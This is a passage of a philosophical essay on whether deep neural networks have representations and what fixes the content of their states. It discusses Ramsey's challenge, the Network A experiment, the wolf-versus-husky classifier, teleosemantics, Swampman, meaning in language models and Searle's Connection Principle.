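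In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) argues that Ramsey's argument depends on picturing explicit representations as words on a page, a picture Kirsh had criticised. A sentence in a computer's memory may be scattered across many addresses, and it counts as that sentence because of how the processor is disposed to read it. So even a clear case of explicit representation depends on dispositions. This shows that a state can both be a representation and cause dispositions. Ramsey can accept that, because he denies only that causing dispositions is enough to make a state a representation. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that weights are representations for some other reason.

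### Sixteen sentences and a seventeenth

Ramsey had argued earlier, with Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, that certain networks contain nothing that could be a belief. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) starts from the everyday assumption that beliefs are separate states. Henry, for example, can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. One belief can also lead someone to a conclusion without another belief playing a part. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or on both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he relied on.

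To show that a network might not work like this, they trained Network A to judge whether 16 sentences about dogs, cats and fish were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. Ten of the sentences, such as "Fish have gills", were true, and six, such as "Cats have fins", were false. Backpropagation adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B the same way on those 16 sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

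In some older models of memory, each sentence had its own node in a diagram, and a researcher could delete one sentence without changing the others. If Network A had worked like that, Network B should have looked like Network A with one part added. Instead, the weights and biases differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to any particular sentence. In each network, many weights and hidden units contributed to every answer, and each weight contributed to many answers. Ramsey and his co-authors concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They added that networks trained on slightly different lists would all store that information, but would share no feature describable in terms of units and weights that distinguished them from networks that don't store it.

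The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same sentences can also end up with different weights throughout. Finding out what the seventeenth sentence contributed would require starting both networks from the same weights, or training Network A on that sentence too and seeing which weights changed.

Such a network might also be able to lose one item at a time, as Henry did. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and five biases) and only 16 answers, so some combination of small changes to those numbers will normally shift one answer and leave the other 15 almost unchanged. But that combination would involve much of the network, and it wouldn't be a part that could be at work on one occasion and idle on another, so it would answer the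 example of Henry but not that of Clouseau.

Ramsey and colleagues consider the proposal that a belief is a pattern of activation. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 in the network's four hidden units, and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today. The belief could instead be the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but they object that these dispositions are inseparable in the network, so one can't be active while another is idle.

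They concede that finding separate encodings hidden in such a network would seriously threaten their argument. They had no reason to expect such encodings, but no proof that they were impossible. Network A is also a poor place to look for them, since it computes its output in a single pass and never draws one conclusion from another. Researchers have since found features for particular concepts in much larger networks, and these features can be active in one run and inactive in the next.

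The argument was that if human memory works like Network A, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them. In a comment on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey describes the conclusion of his later book as conditional too. For a deep network, we don't need the condition, because we are asking about the network itself. But the argument shows only that a network like A has no separate beliefs. This doesn't count against tacit representation, which doesn't consist of separate stored items. Ramsey and his co-authors say that Network A stores information about the sentences, distributed throughout the network.

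### Weights that resemble a task

Ramsey later based an objection on this kind of storage. As Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez report, he doubts that exactly the same weights can represent several distinct things at once. If all 73 numbers together represent both that dogs have fur and that fish have gills, it is hard to say why these are two representations rather than one.

They answer by dividing the weights into fan-ins, following a proposal by O'Brien and Opie in "How do connectionist networks compute?" (2006). A hidden unit's fan-in is the list of weights on its incoming connections. O'Brien and Opie suggest that in a successful network, the fan-ins structurally resemble aspects of the task. If so, weights could be representations in the structural sense that Ramsey accepts.

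A unit that takes input from three pixels in a row, with a fan-in of 1, 0, −1, illustrates how this might work. If the brightness of the pixels is 1, 0.5, 0, the weighted sum is 1. If the brightness is reversed, the sum is −1, and if all three pixels are equally bright, it is 0. The unit therefore responds most strongly when brightness falls from left to right, as its weights do. This resemblance explains the response, because the weighted sum is higher when the brighter pixels have the higher weights. Such a resemblance is much closer to what Ramsey asked for than a bare disposition is.

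However, not every fan-in resembles something distinctive. In the toy network that detects when exactly one input is on, both hidden units have the same fan-in, 1 and 1, and differ only in their biases. The proposal also doesn't give each sentence its own vehicle. Network A has four fan-ins and 16 sentences, so a fan-in could at best stand for some general aspect of the animals that bears on many sentences. That may be the right result for know-how, but it would not restore separate beliefs.

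It is also unclear whether the proposal rescues the notion of tacit representation or that of structural representation. If fan-ins represent because they resemble something and the network exploits the resemblance, then they don't represent merely because they dispose the network to behave correctly. Ramsey could accept this and still say that the *tacit* notion explains nothing. A defender can reply that "tacit" describes how a system has a representation, while "structural" describes what makes it a representation. The same weights could then be a structural representation because of the resemblance, and a tacit one because the network never accesses them as a stored item.

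### The contrast with classical theories

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez give two arguments against Ramsey's contrast between classical theories and networks. They say either argument would be enough, and they don't commit to any one notion of representation.

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez argue that networks have structural representations as well. In 1986, Hinton trained a network on the relationships in a family, and it could then infer relationships that were not in its training data. Ramsey had used a family tree as his own example of a structural representation, with names as labels and arrows for relations such as "married to". Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez think that Hinton's network also contains a model of the family, in the relations among its patterns of activation. Similarly, a network that learns to tell mines from rocks produces one cluster of patterns for mines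 and another for rocks, and the distances between patterns reflect relations among the objects.

Ramsey had anticipated the appeal to clusters. He says the clusters show how the hidden units respond, and we can read them as a scheme of representation only if we already assume that the units are representations. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that he looks at patterns one at a time, but the relations among all the patterns matter, and how they match the relations in the world. But the relations among the heights of the mercury in a thermometer that nobody reads also match the relations among temperatures, so a match is not enough for representation. The network also has to use the relations, and we can test this by changing them and seeing whether its answers change accordingly.

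They argue, however, that structural representations fail Ramsey's test too. If someone cuts a map into squares and puts them back in the wrong order, a secret agent who has memorised the right order can still find the way with it. An ordinary map also works only for people who have learned to read maps. Adapting Wittgenstein's argument about mental pictures, they conclude that no structure fits the world by itself, and that even the groove in car B stands for the track only because agents use such things.

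These attacks lead to opposite conclusions about deep networks. If networks have structural representations as good as those of classical theories, something in them represents. If no structure represents without a user, a network's states have only derived intentionality, because they represent only for the people who use the network. The claim about users is hard to believe of car B, which would get round the bend even if nobody had ever read a map. Morgan cites the psychologist Kenneth Craik's example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but works like one in certain respects. A mechanism can use such a resemblance without anyone noticing it.

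### What generalising requires

In "The Physics of Representation", the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argues that if a network responds correctly to pictures it was not trained on, it must have internal states that mirror the structure of the world the pictures come from. The network could not have learned the right response to each possible picture separately, because even a picture of only 100 pixels, each black or white, can take more than 10³⁰ forms.

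Even Network A generalised a little. Its training covered 16 of the 21 possible combinations of three animals and seven properties. Ramsey and colleagues report that it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. The input code for "Cats have legs" differs in two places from both the code for "Cats have fleas", which the network had learned to accept, and the code for "Cats have fins", which it had learned to reject. So it could not have got that answer just by copying the nearest example. Still, two guesses would both be right by chance one time in four.

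Poldrack's argument gives good reason to think that a network that generalises widely is not just looking up memorised answers. It is less clear that the network's states must *represent* the structure they fit, since a key can fit a lock without representing it. To meet Ramsey's challenge, Poldrack needs to show that the network uses some of its states to stand in for things in the world, and successful generalisation alone doesn't show that.

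### Organisms, oil lights and receptors

Another way to defend the receptor notion is to limit it to organisms, or to systems that we construe as organisms. This excludes the firing pin, since a gun is not an organism. But it still counts too many things as representations. Stressful events reliably trigger adrenaline in animals, and few people would say that the adrenaline represents those events, though Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content relies on biological function, says something like this. Under this restriction, whether a deep network has representations would also depend on us, since we choose whether to see it as an organism.

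Morgan argues instead that the receptor and structural notions cover the same states. One system shares structure with another if there is a homomorphism from the other's states to its own. This is a mapping f such that whenever x stands in relation R to y, f(x) stands in a corresponding relation S to f(y). Fruit flies, for example, have cells whose activity rises with temperature, so R is "hotter than" and S is "more active than". The mapping may send many states to one, as a car's oil light does when it sorts all levels of oil into "enough" and "too little". The light makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge, but it still measures the oil level.

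Morgan relies on the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's version of the structural notion. It requires that one system be homomorphic with another, that causal relations establish and sustain the homomorphism, and that the first system guide behaviour towards the second. Dretske's receptors meet all three requirements. They vary with some condition, and the system uses them to guide behaviour that succeeds only if it suits that condition. If Morgan is right, the rods of car A represent the walls just as much as the groove of car B represents the track, and Ramsey has to accept both as representations or reject both.

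Activations meet these requirements better than weights do, because they keep changing with each input. Training fits the weights to the examples, but nothing maintains that fit once training ends. If English changed, a language model's weights would stay the same. One could then say that the model misrepresents English, or that its weights no longer meet the conditions for representing it.

### Clocks in plants

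According to Morgan, passing Ramsey's test would not make a deep network's representations mental, because plants pass it too. Nearly all organisms have a circadian clock, a biochemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps synchronized with the Earth's rotation. The clock has the same structure as the cycle of day and night, light maintains the match, and the organism uses the clock to time its activities. Gallistel himself counts such clocks as representations. A Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years, has a clock that still regulates its metabolism. But that clock no longer represents the day, because its period is 47 hours and it does not respond to daylight.

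Even if a mental representation has to work in the absence of what it represents, as a thought about Paris does, some plants' clocks meet this condition too. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves during the night to face where the sun will rise, and can go on doing so for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis* plants prepare a chemical defence against insects overnight, also in the dark. Ramsey told Morgan that plant clocks might well count as structural representations. He never meant his test to pick out minds, and he intended car B to show that a mindless system can pass it.

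Morgan points out that even researchers who call plants cognitive in a minimal sense don't say that plants have minds, although someone could accept the argument's premises and draw that conclusion. The objection also allows that structural representations could be part of a mind. Morgan compares them to atoms, which make thinking possible but aren't distinctive of it. Morgan defers the question of what would make a representation mental, but suggests that the answer lies in abilities such as remembering particular events, imagining future ones and forming mental images.

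## What would fix the content of a network's states

Suppose that some of a network's states do meet Ramsey's challenge and work as representations. We would still need to know what they are about. Researchers once built an image classifier that makes this hard to say. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through a ready-made image network and trained a simple classifier on its activations. On 60 new photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow, or a pale background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour and pose made no difference. (The researchers made a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice what was wrong with it.)

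Call the internal state that leads to the answer "wolf" S. It could stand for wolves, for snow, or for "wolf or snow", and the choice settles when the state is wrong. If we read the absence of S as a denial, the verdicts are:

| Picture | S | If S means "wolf" | If S means "snow" | If S means "wolf or snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | on | right | right | right |
| Husky on snow | on | wrong | right | right |
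| Wolf on grass | off | wrong | right | wrong |
| Husky on grass | off | right | right | right |

*Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) lists four widely accepted conditions on an account of content. The account should fit scientific practice, allow for misrepresentation, give a principled way to assign a definite content to a particular state, and explain content without relying on notions like meaning. The last condition rules out saying that S is about wolves just because the researchers named the output "wolf". Their label would give S at most derived intentionality.

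### Covariation and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever it reliably occurs with. In the training photographs, S occurs with wolves as often as with snow. Suppose we then test the classifier on 50 new photographs of wolves, 40 of them on snow, and 50 of huskies, 10 of them on snow. S occurs for the 50 photographs with snow, 40 of which show wolves. S carries information about both wolves and snow, but more about snow, so if a state is about its best correlate, S is about snow.

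But then the classifier makes no mistakes about huskies on snow. If pale sand also triggers S, the classifier isn't mistaken about sand either, because the best correlate of S is "snow or pale sand". Whatever triggers the state becomes part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause. If a horse in poor light also causes it, we want to say that the state misrepresents the horse as a dog. But the correlation alone is equally consistent with the state correctly representing "dog, or horse in poor light".

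Which conditions are good for a state depends on what the state is about, so saying that it is about whatever causes it in good conditions doesn't settle its content. Snow under a husky is a bad condition for detecting wolves but a good one for detecting snow. We would also have to choose which cause in a chain S is about, because S correlates with the snow, the light it reflects into the camera, and the pale pixels the camera records.

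Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal links depend on which. Horses cause the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if horses didn't, so the state is about dogs. This test favours snow over wolves as the content of S, since wolves cause S only through the snow they stand on. But snow causes S only through pale pixels, so the test seems to favour the pixels over snow.

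Landau and Keren raise the disjunction problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the suggestion by Huh and colleagues (2024) that large networks are converging on a model of one underlying reality. Huh and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then checked whether the same pairs produce similar activations in other networks. They found that these patterns of similarity match more closely among bigger and better networks, even when some process images and others text. Landau and Keren reply that such a match doesn't fix what any state is about. Two classifiers trained on the 20 photographs would probably match very closely, even though both would have learned about snow.

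Some of the agreement may also be accidental. Landau and Keren report a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible chance correlations grows with the size of the models. When they corrected for this, much of the agreement disappeared, though some agreement on local structure remained. Landau and Keren say that to show what a network represents, researchers would need to identify which states carry content and explain how each contributes to success and failure at a task.

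### Functions from evolution and from learning

Teleosemantics bases content on function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, or of helping the animal respond to. Something can have a function and fail to perform it, so the theory allows for error. Landau and Keren associate the classical version with Millikan and treat Dretske's account as a related one.

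Functions can be indefinite too. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Fodor's complaint that if all and only the flies around a fly-catching animal are small dark flying things, then evolution has favoured catching flies and catching small dark flying things to exactly the same extent. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers the snap, but still disagree about whether its content is more like "frog food" or "small moving object".

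Different versions of the theory give different answers about S. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's version, in which a perceptual state's content depends on what it has the function of responding to. Training recruited S because snow produced it, which suggests that S is about snow. On Millikan's version, content depends on what must be true for the mechanisms that use the state to succeed. The classifier answers "wolf" when S occurs, and in training this was correct only because there was a wolf. S is therefore about wolves on her version, and it misrepresents a husky on snow.

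Networks have no ancestors that survived because of their internal states, so those states would have no content under a theory that requires evolution. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relaxes this requirement. As Landau and Keren explain it, learning and design can also give a state a function, provided that the state comes to contribute reliably to successful behaviour. Its content depends on what explains the success. In training, S's link to snow helped only because snow appeared with wolves, so Shea's theory also seems to favour wolves as the content of S.

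### What gradient descent selects for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. Function depends on whether something is there because of what it does, and this is true of a trained weight even though the comparison with evolution is loose. Natural selection works on a population of organisms that vary, whereas gradient descent keeps adjusting one network.

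In a simple example, a unit has two inputs. The first, s, is 1 if there is snow and 0 if not. The second, m, measures how wolf-like the muzzle looks. It is 0 for a husky and, because muzzles are hard to make out, only 0.2 for a wolf. The output is w₁s + w₂m, which should be 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky. Both weights start at 0.

For a wolf on snow, the output is 0, and the slope of the squared error is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2 for w₁ and 2 × (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.4 for w₂. Gradient descent therefore raises w₁ five times as fast as w₂. A husky on grass makes both inputs 0 and changes nothing. Training on these two kinds of picture ends with w₁ at about 0.96 and w₂ at about 0.19:

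| Picture | s | m | Output | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | yes |
| Husky on grass | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | yes |
| Husky on snow | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | no |
| Wolf on grass | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | no |

Gradient descent does supply a function. The weight on snow is high because raising it reduced the loss, and the same procedure would have lowered it if raising it had increased the loss.

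However, the function doesn't distinguish wolves from snow. If the person who labelled the training pictures had sorted them by snow and never noticed the animals, every label, slope and weight would have been the same. We could say that S is about wolves because the labeller was thinking of wolves, but then its content is at least partly derived from someone else's thoughts. If we leave out the labeller's thoughts, nothing in the training determines whether S is about wolves or snow.

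More varied training pictures rule out some of the possible contents. If we add a husky on snow to the training set, the loss reaches zero only when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5. The unit then classifies all four kinds of picture correctly from the muzzle alone. Its training no longer fits the content "snow", but still fits both "wolf" and "wolf-like muzzle". A network trained on a huge variety of examples has far fewer rival contents than our classifier, but it may still have more than one. The same seems true of the frog, so this is not a reason to treat networks differently from animals.

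### Random weights and Swampman

Before training, a network's weights are random, but its activations already correlate with its inputs. The activations therefore have content according to a covariation theory, but not according to teleosemantics, because they have no function yet.

Some weights happen to start at useful values and hardly move during training. These weights can still have a function, even though they got their values by luck. Mutations also arise by luck, and a mutation can acquire a function once selection preserves it for what it does. Similarly, gradient descent would have changed the weight if its value had been increasing the loss. This reasoning does not give a function to a weight that made no difference to the loss, even though it belongs to a trained network.

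In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. This "Swampman" would behave like an ordinary person. But he would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything, so on classical teleosemantics none of his states would be about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* calls this an arguably bad result.

A swamp network would be easier to produce than Swampman. Someone who kept picking pairs of weights at random would eventually get the trained unit's weights, 0.96 and 0.19, and the resulting unit would treat every picture as the trained one does. Teleosemantics gives content to the trained unit's states but not to the randomly produced unit's, although no test could distinguish the units. Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states would have no settled content, but thinks they could acquire it as he interacted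 with the world and learned from feedback. A network with fixed weights can't acquire content this way, though people might supply a kind of selection by keeping it because it works.

Swampman is a problem for theories on which a state's content depends on its history, but training gives networks a history of roughly the right kind. If history doesn't matter, content must depend on things like a state's causes and effects, which states of networks also have. The case is also less troubling for networks than for people, because it is persuasive largely when we picture Swampman as someone who thinks and feels, and we are supposing that networks feel nothing.

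### Does function presuppose content?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics leaves something more basic unexplained, namely how a system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. Wu is interested in states with three marks:

- The state stands for some particular feature of the world or of the system.
- The system's operations on the state are sensitive to what it is about, and not only to its place in a statistical pattern.
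- The state can be wrong, and its being wrong counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in the eyes of an observer.

Wu contrasts these states with statistical encodings, such as a network's weights and activations, which compress regularities in data. It is an open question whether any statistical encodings also have the three marks.

Wu accepts natural selection, which requires no representation, but objects that selection gives a state content only if something downstream already uses that state as a guide. A system that uses its states as guides already represents, so explaining how it came to do so would require appealing to some earlier use, and so on. Wu finds the same pattern in four other approaches, including Fodor's theory that thinking is computation over mental symbols, and concludes that an adequate theory must describe the transition to representation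 without assuming any representation beforehand.

The two-input unit suggests a reply. Before training, its output was always zero, so it used nothing as a guide. Gradient descent then made the output depend on snow, without any earlier representation inside the unit. Baker and colleagues also require little of a representation's user, which they define as whatever process takes in the representation and performs the task. Wu could answer that we have explained only a pattern of causes and effects, not why it amounts to sensitivity to content. That is a reasonable demand, but it is close to Ramsey's and doesn't start a regress.

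The third mark is a bigger problem for the classifier. During training, software outside the network compares the answers with the labels and computes the loss. After training, nothing in the classifier registers that it misclassified a husky on snow. A language model that runs a program it has written, reads the error message and corrects the program comes closer to having this mark.

Wu also proposes looking for content in cases where content and statistics would lead a system to different outputs. If the system has content, we would expect it to follow the content in these cases. A husky on snow is such a case for our classifier, which follows the statistics. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models failed in a similar way, for example when researchers changed the order or wording of a logic problem. Wu offers these studies only as an illustration, and we can learn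 little from them about the models of late 2026.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation: carrying information, carrying it in a usable form, and actually being used. They don't rank the levels, which suit different kinds of research, or try to find one correct theory. At Level 1, S represents wolves, snow and pale pixels at once.

At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a format the system could use. Information can meet one condition without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain activity but not help the rat find its way out. Researchers typically test for a usable format with a linear decoder,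 a probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations.

Level 2 allows for error. People often see faces in electric sockets. If a brain region responds to sockets just as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it correctly represents "face or socket". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to a socket is a misrepresentation. Likewise, S misrepresents a husky on snow if the task is to find wolves. The format can also produce errors, when two kinds of input cause different patterns but a simple decoder can't separate them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 can't settle disagreements about what the task is.

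At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. Electrical stimulation of the brain's face region makes people see face-like things, and damage to that region impairs face recognition. Researchers can also learn what a system uses by changing the stimulus. Frogs hunt cardboard cut-outs that share only a worm's general shape and movement, so they probably don't rely on its other features. If we painted out the snow behind a wolf and the classifier then answered "husky", we would know that it had relied on the snow. We would then know what drives S, but that wouldn't settle what S is about, just as similar experiments haven't settled what the frog's states are about.

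Baker and colleagues think a system could plausibly have all this and still lack a mind, understanding and beliefs. Philosophers often claim that original representation distinguishes minds from other systems. If so, it presumably involves more than the three levels describe. Baker and colleagues also note that "representation" sometimes names an ability rather than a mechanism. If we say that someone can represent the meaning of "unicorn", we may be describing the ability that needs explaining. Our classifier supports their view about minds, because S carries information about snow in a usable format and determines the answer, but few people would say the classifier has a mind.

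### Words without intentions

A language model trained only on text has never received a picture of a wolf, so it is harder to see how its states could be about wolves. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) presents a version of a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. Its messages may look sensible, but the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, and its signals seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

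*The Vector Grounding Problem* rejects this conclusion for language models. It argues that a state needs some connection to the thing itself, and that giving a system pictures would not solve the problem because connecting a word to an image only connects one representation to another. Language models might have such a connection because wolves affected what people wrote, the writing shaped the weights, and training can give the resulting states a function.

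Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this is not enough for a model's words to have meaning. Their first premise is that words need a speaker with certain intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, so the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since marks and sounds could follow endlessly many conventions, and a speaker's intentions help determine which apply.

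The intentions this premise requires can be implicit. Sita doesn't need to think about conventions or be able to state them. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her implicit intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions. One reason they give is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, but that is true only of the list the model starts with. In later layers, the activations for "bat" also depend on the surrounding words, so they can differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. Experiments are needed to determine whether some of those activations work like Sita's two concepts, and their account of implicit intentions helps to specify what to look for.

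They also imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistics of the text, a model would learn the same weights from either language. This case and that of the labeller who sorts pictures by snow both show that the weights alone don't fix content. That is consistent with teleosemantics, on which two identical sets of weights can differ in content because different things shaped them.

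Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, internal states could still have content. A frog's visual states may be about flies although the frog doesn't intend to communicate anything. An output can also differ in content from the state that produces it. The researchers gave the classifier's answer "wolf" its meaning by choosing the label, but S could still be about snow.

### Doing without content

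The philosopher Frances Egan takes a deflationary view of mental content. Egan holds that the essential part of a computational theory is its description of the mathematical function a system computes, and that talk of what the system's states are about is a gloss connecting the mathematics to the task we want to understand. For the two-input unit, the theory proper is the formula 0.96s + 0.19m. On this view, we can say that the unit's output represents wolves when we want to explain why it did so well in training and snow when we want to explain its mistakes, without having to choose between the two.

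A defender of content can accept much of this and point out that some glosses are objectively better than others. We can predict the unit's answers to new pictures if we gloss it as "snow", but not if we gloss it as "wolf". Wu, who discusses Egan's view in a footnote, adds that even if content is a matter of interpretation, we can still ask what makes some physical systems fit for the interpretation. Egan's view also applies to people. If it is right, our own neural states have content only under a gloss, just as a network's states do.

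Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, do not attribute content to networks. Engineers often take the activations from one layer of a trained network, called an embedding, and use them for another task. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this makes the embedding a representation for the engineer but doesn't show that it is one for the network. They point out that an embedding corresponds to a particular picture rather than a general property, and that the picture can't be recovered from it because many different inputs produce the same embedding. They also argue that nobody has broken a network's processing down into operations on symbols.

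Neither point about embeddings is decisive. A single wolf can cause someone to think "that's a wolf", even though the thought involves a general property and nobody could reconstruct the wolf from it. The point about symbols matters more, but it is narrow. Beckmann and colleagues deny that networks contain symbols like those of a classical computer. In a footnote, they quote the cognitive scientist Francisco Varela, who regarded the broad notion of representation as relatively uncontroversial but objected to the further claim that it takes the form of a symbolic code. A state can have the function of indicating something without being a symbol in a code, so one can accept most of what Beckmann and colleagues say about symbols and still hold that S has content.

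Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, takes a position in between, that a trained network as a whole represents its subject, but only as a highly idealised scientific model does. In a simple regression, nearly every term stands for something we can name, but Duede found no good evidence that this is generally true of a deep network's units and weights. Our two-input unit is more like the regression, so we can't assume that a deep network's weights are as easy to interpret. Duede's main reason for saying that networks represent is that scientists interpret their inputs and outputs as standing for things, which again gives only derived content.

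### Content with no vehicle of its own

S is an activation, but what the unit has learned is stored in its weights. If the weights have a tacit content, it is presumably something like "where there is snow, there is a wolf". When the unit classifies a picture, the weights take the unit from snow to the answer without any separate state that has this content.

A covariation theory has trouble with tacit content in a network's weights. The weights vary only with the training set, not with the picture being classified, so the theory would make them about the training photographs, in which wolves did stand on snow. The rule linking snow to wolves fails for wolves and huskies in general, but the theory gives us no reason to call that an error.

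Some versions of teleosemantics can count this as an error. Neander's doesn't fit the weights well, because their function is to produce correct answers, not to indicate something. Chandler's definition of tacit belief fits them better. The weights can perform their function only if wolves stand on snow and huskies don't, and nothing in the unit checks this. By Chandler's definition, the unit therefore tacitly believes it, and the belief is false once we show the unit a husky on snow. But by the same definition, a key tacitly believes that its lock has a certain shape, because it can perform its function only if the lock has that shape, and nothing in the key checks this.

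Dretske requires a tacit belief to connect states that already represent something, which excludes the key. This requirement also explains how weights could have content without a separate vehicle. If the input s is about snow and the output is about wolves, the weight connecting them can tacitly represent that snow goes with wolves. The tacit content comes from the states at either end, so it is only as definite as their content. If s could equally be about pale pixels, the weight could equally represent that pale pixels go with wolves.

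In a deep network, the connection between two such states usually runs through many weights, which also help to connect other things. This makes it hard to meet Landau and Keren's demand that we identify the particular vehicles of content. The three levels that Baker and colleagues describe don't help much either. Their examples of internal states are things like activations, which later parts of a system can respond to, but no part of a network takes the weights themselves as input. We can apply the Level 3 test by changing the weights, but almost any large change will affect the output. The test would be informative if a change affected only the cases covered by the rule.

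Wu's three marks seem to exclude tacit content, since they require a system to operate on a state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and a network in use doesn't operate on its weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave more room for tacit content, because they describe an implicit intention as a connection rather than a stored item. But like Dretske, they need a representation that the connection links to behaviour. Egan can apply a gloss to weights as easily as to activations, but the content she assigns would still be only a gloss.

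In *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Beckmann and colleagues describe something very like Dennett's tacit know-how but don't call it representation. They borrow an image from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that past experiences settle into habits as sediment settles at the bottom of a liquid. We don't keep the experiences as separate items, but they shape how we perceive and act. They suggest that training similarly changes all the weights without storing the examples. A follower of Dretske could accept this description and still say that the weights tacitly represent something, if the activations they connect have content.

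## Arguments that mental representation needs consciousness

If content can be explained by covariation or function, without reference to consciousness, then a network that feels nothing can still have states about wolves or snow. Searle (1990) disagreed in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, arguing that we have no notion of original intentionality apart from consciousness. According to his Connection Principle, every unconscious intentional state must be accessible, in principle, to consciousness.

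The principle allows for unconscious beliefs. People who know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris still believe it in dreamless sleep, and the belief can become conscious when they wake. Searle calls such states "shallow unconscious" (González-Castán 1999, *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*). A "deep unconscious" state would be one that could never become conscious. Some linguists say, for example, that speakers represent rules of grammar that no speaker could ever become aware of. Searle denies that deep unconscious mental states exist.

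### Aspectual shape and the six steps

The argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Suppose Ann wants a glass of water but thinks "H₂O" is the name of a poison. She wants water and does not want H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle calls the way a mental state presents its object the state's aspectual shape. A state about wolves and a state about snow have different objects, but a desire for water and a desire for H₂O would differ only in aspectual shape.

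The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Original intentionality is different from the "as-if" intentionality that we ascribe when we say that a dry lawn is thirsty. Only original intentionality is mental.
2. Every state with original intentionality, conscious or unconscious, has an aspectual shape.
3. No description of behaviour or of the brain's physiology can fully capture an aspectual shape.
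4. But while a mental state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except physiology.
5. An unconscious intentional state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it is a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. So an unconscious mental state consists in a feature of the brain that is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

(González-Castán discusses the version in Searle's 1992 book, which takes seven steps to the same conclusion.)

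The argument depends mostly on step 3. Ann will walk to the tap whether she thinks of what comes out of it as water or as H₂O. Even a complete record of her neurons would not contain the phrase "thinks of it as water", so we would have to infer that. But this alone doesn't show that the facts about her neurons leave open how she thinks of it. A complete record of the molecules in the atmosphere would not contain the word "storm" either, yet the molecules determine whether there is a storm.

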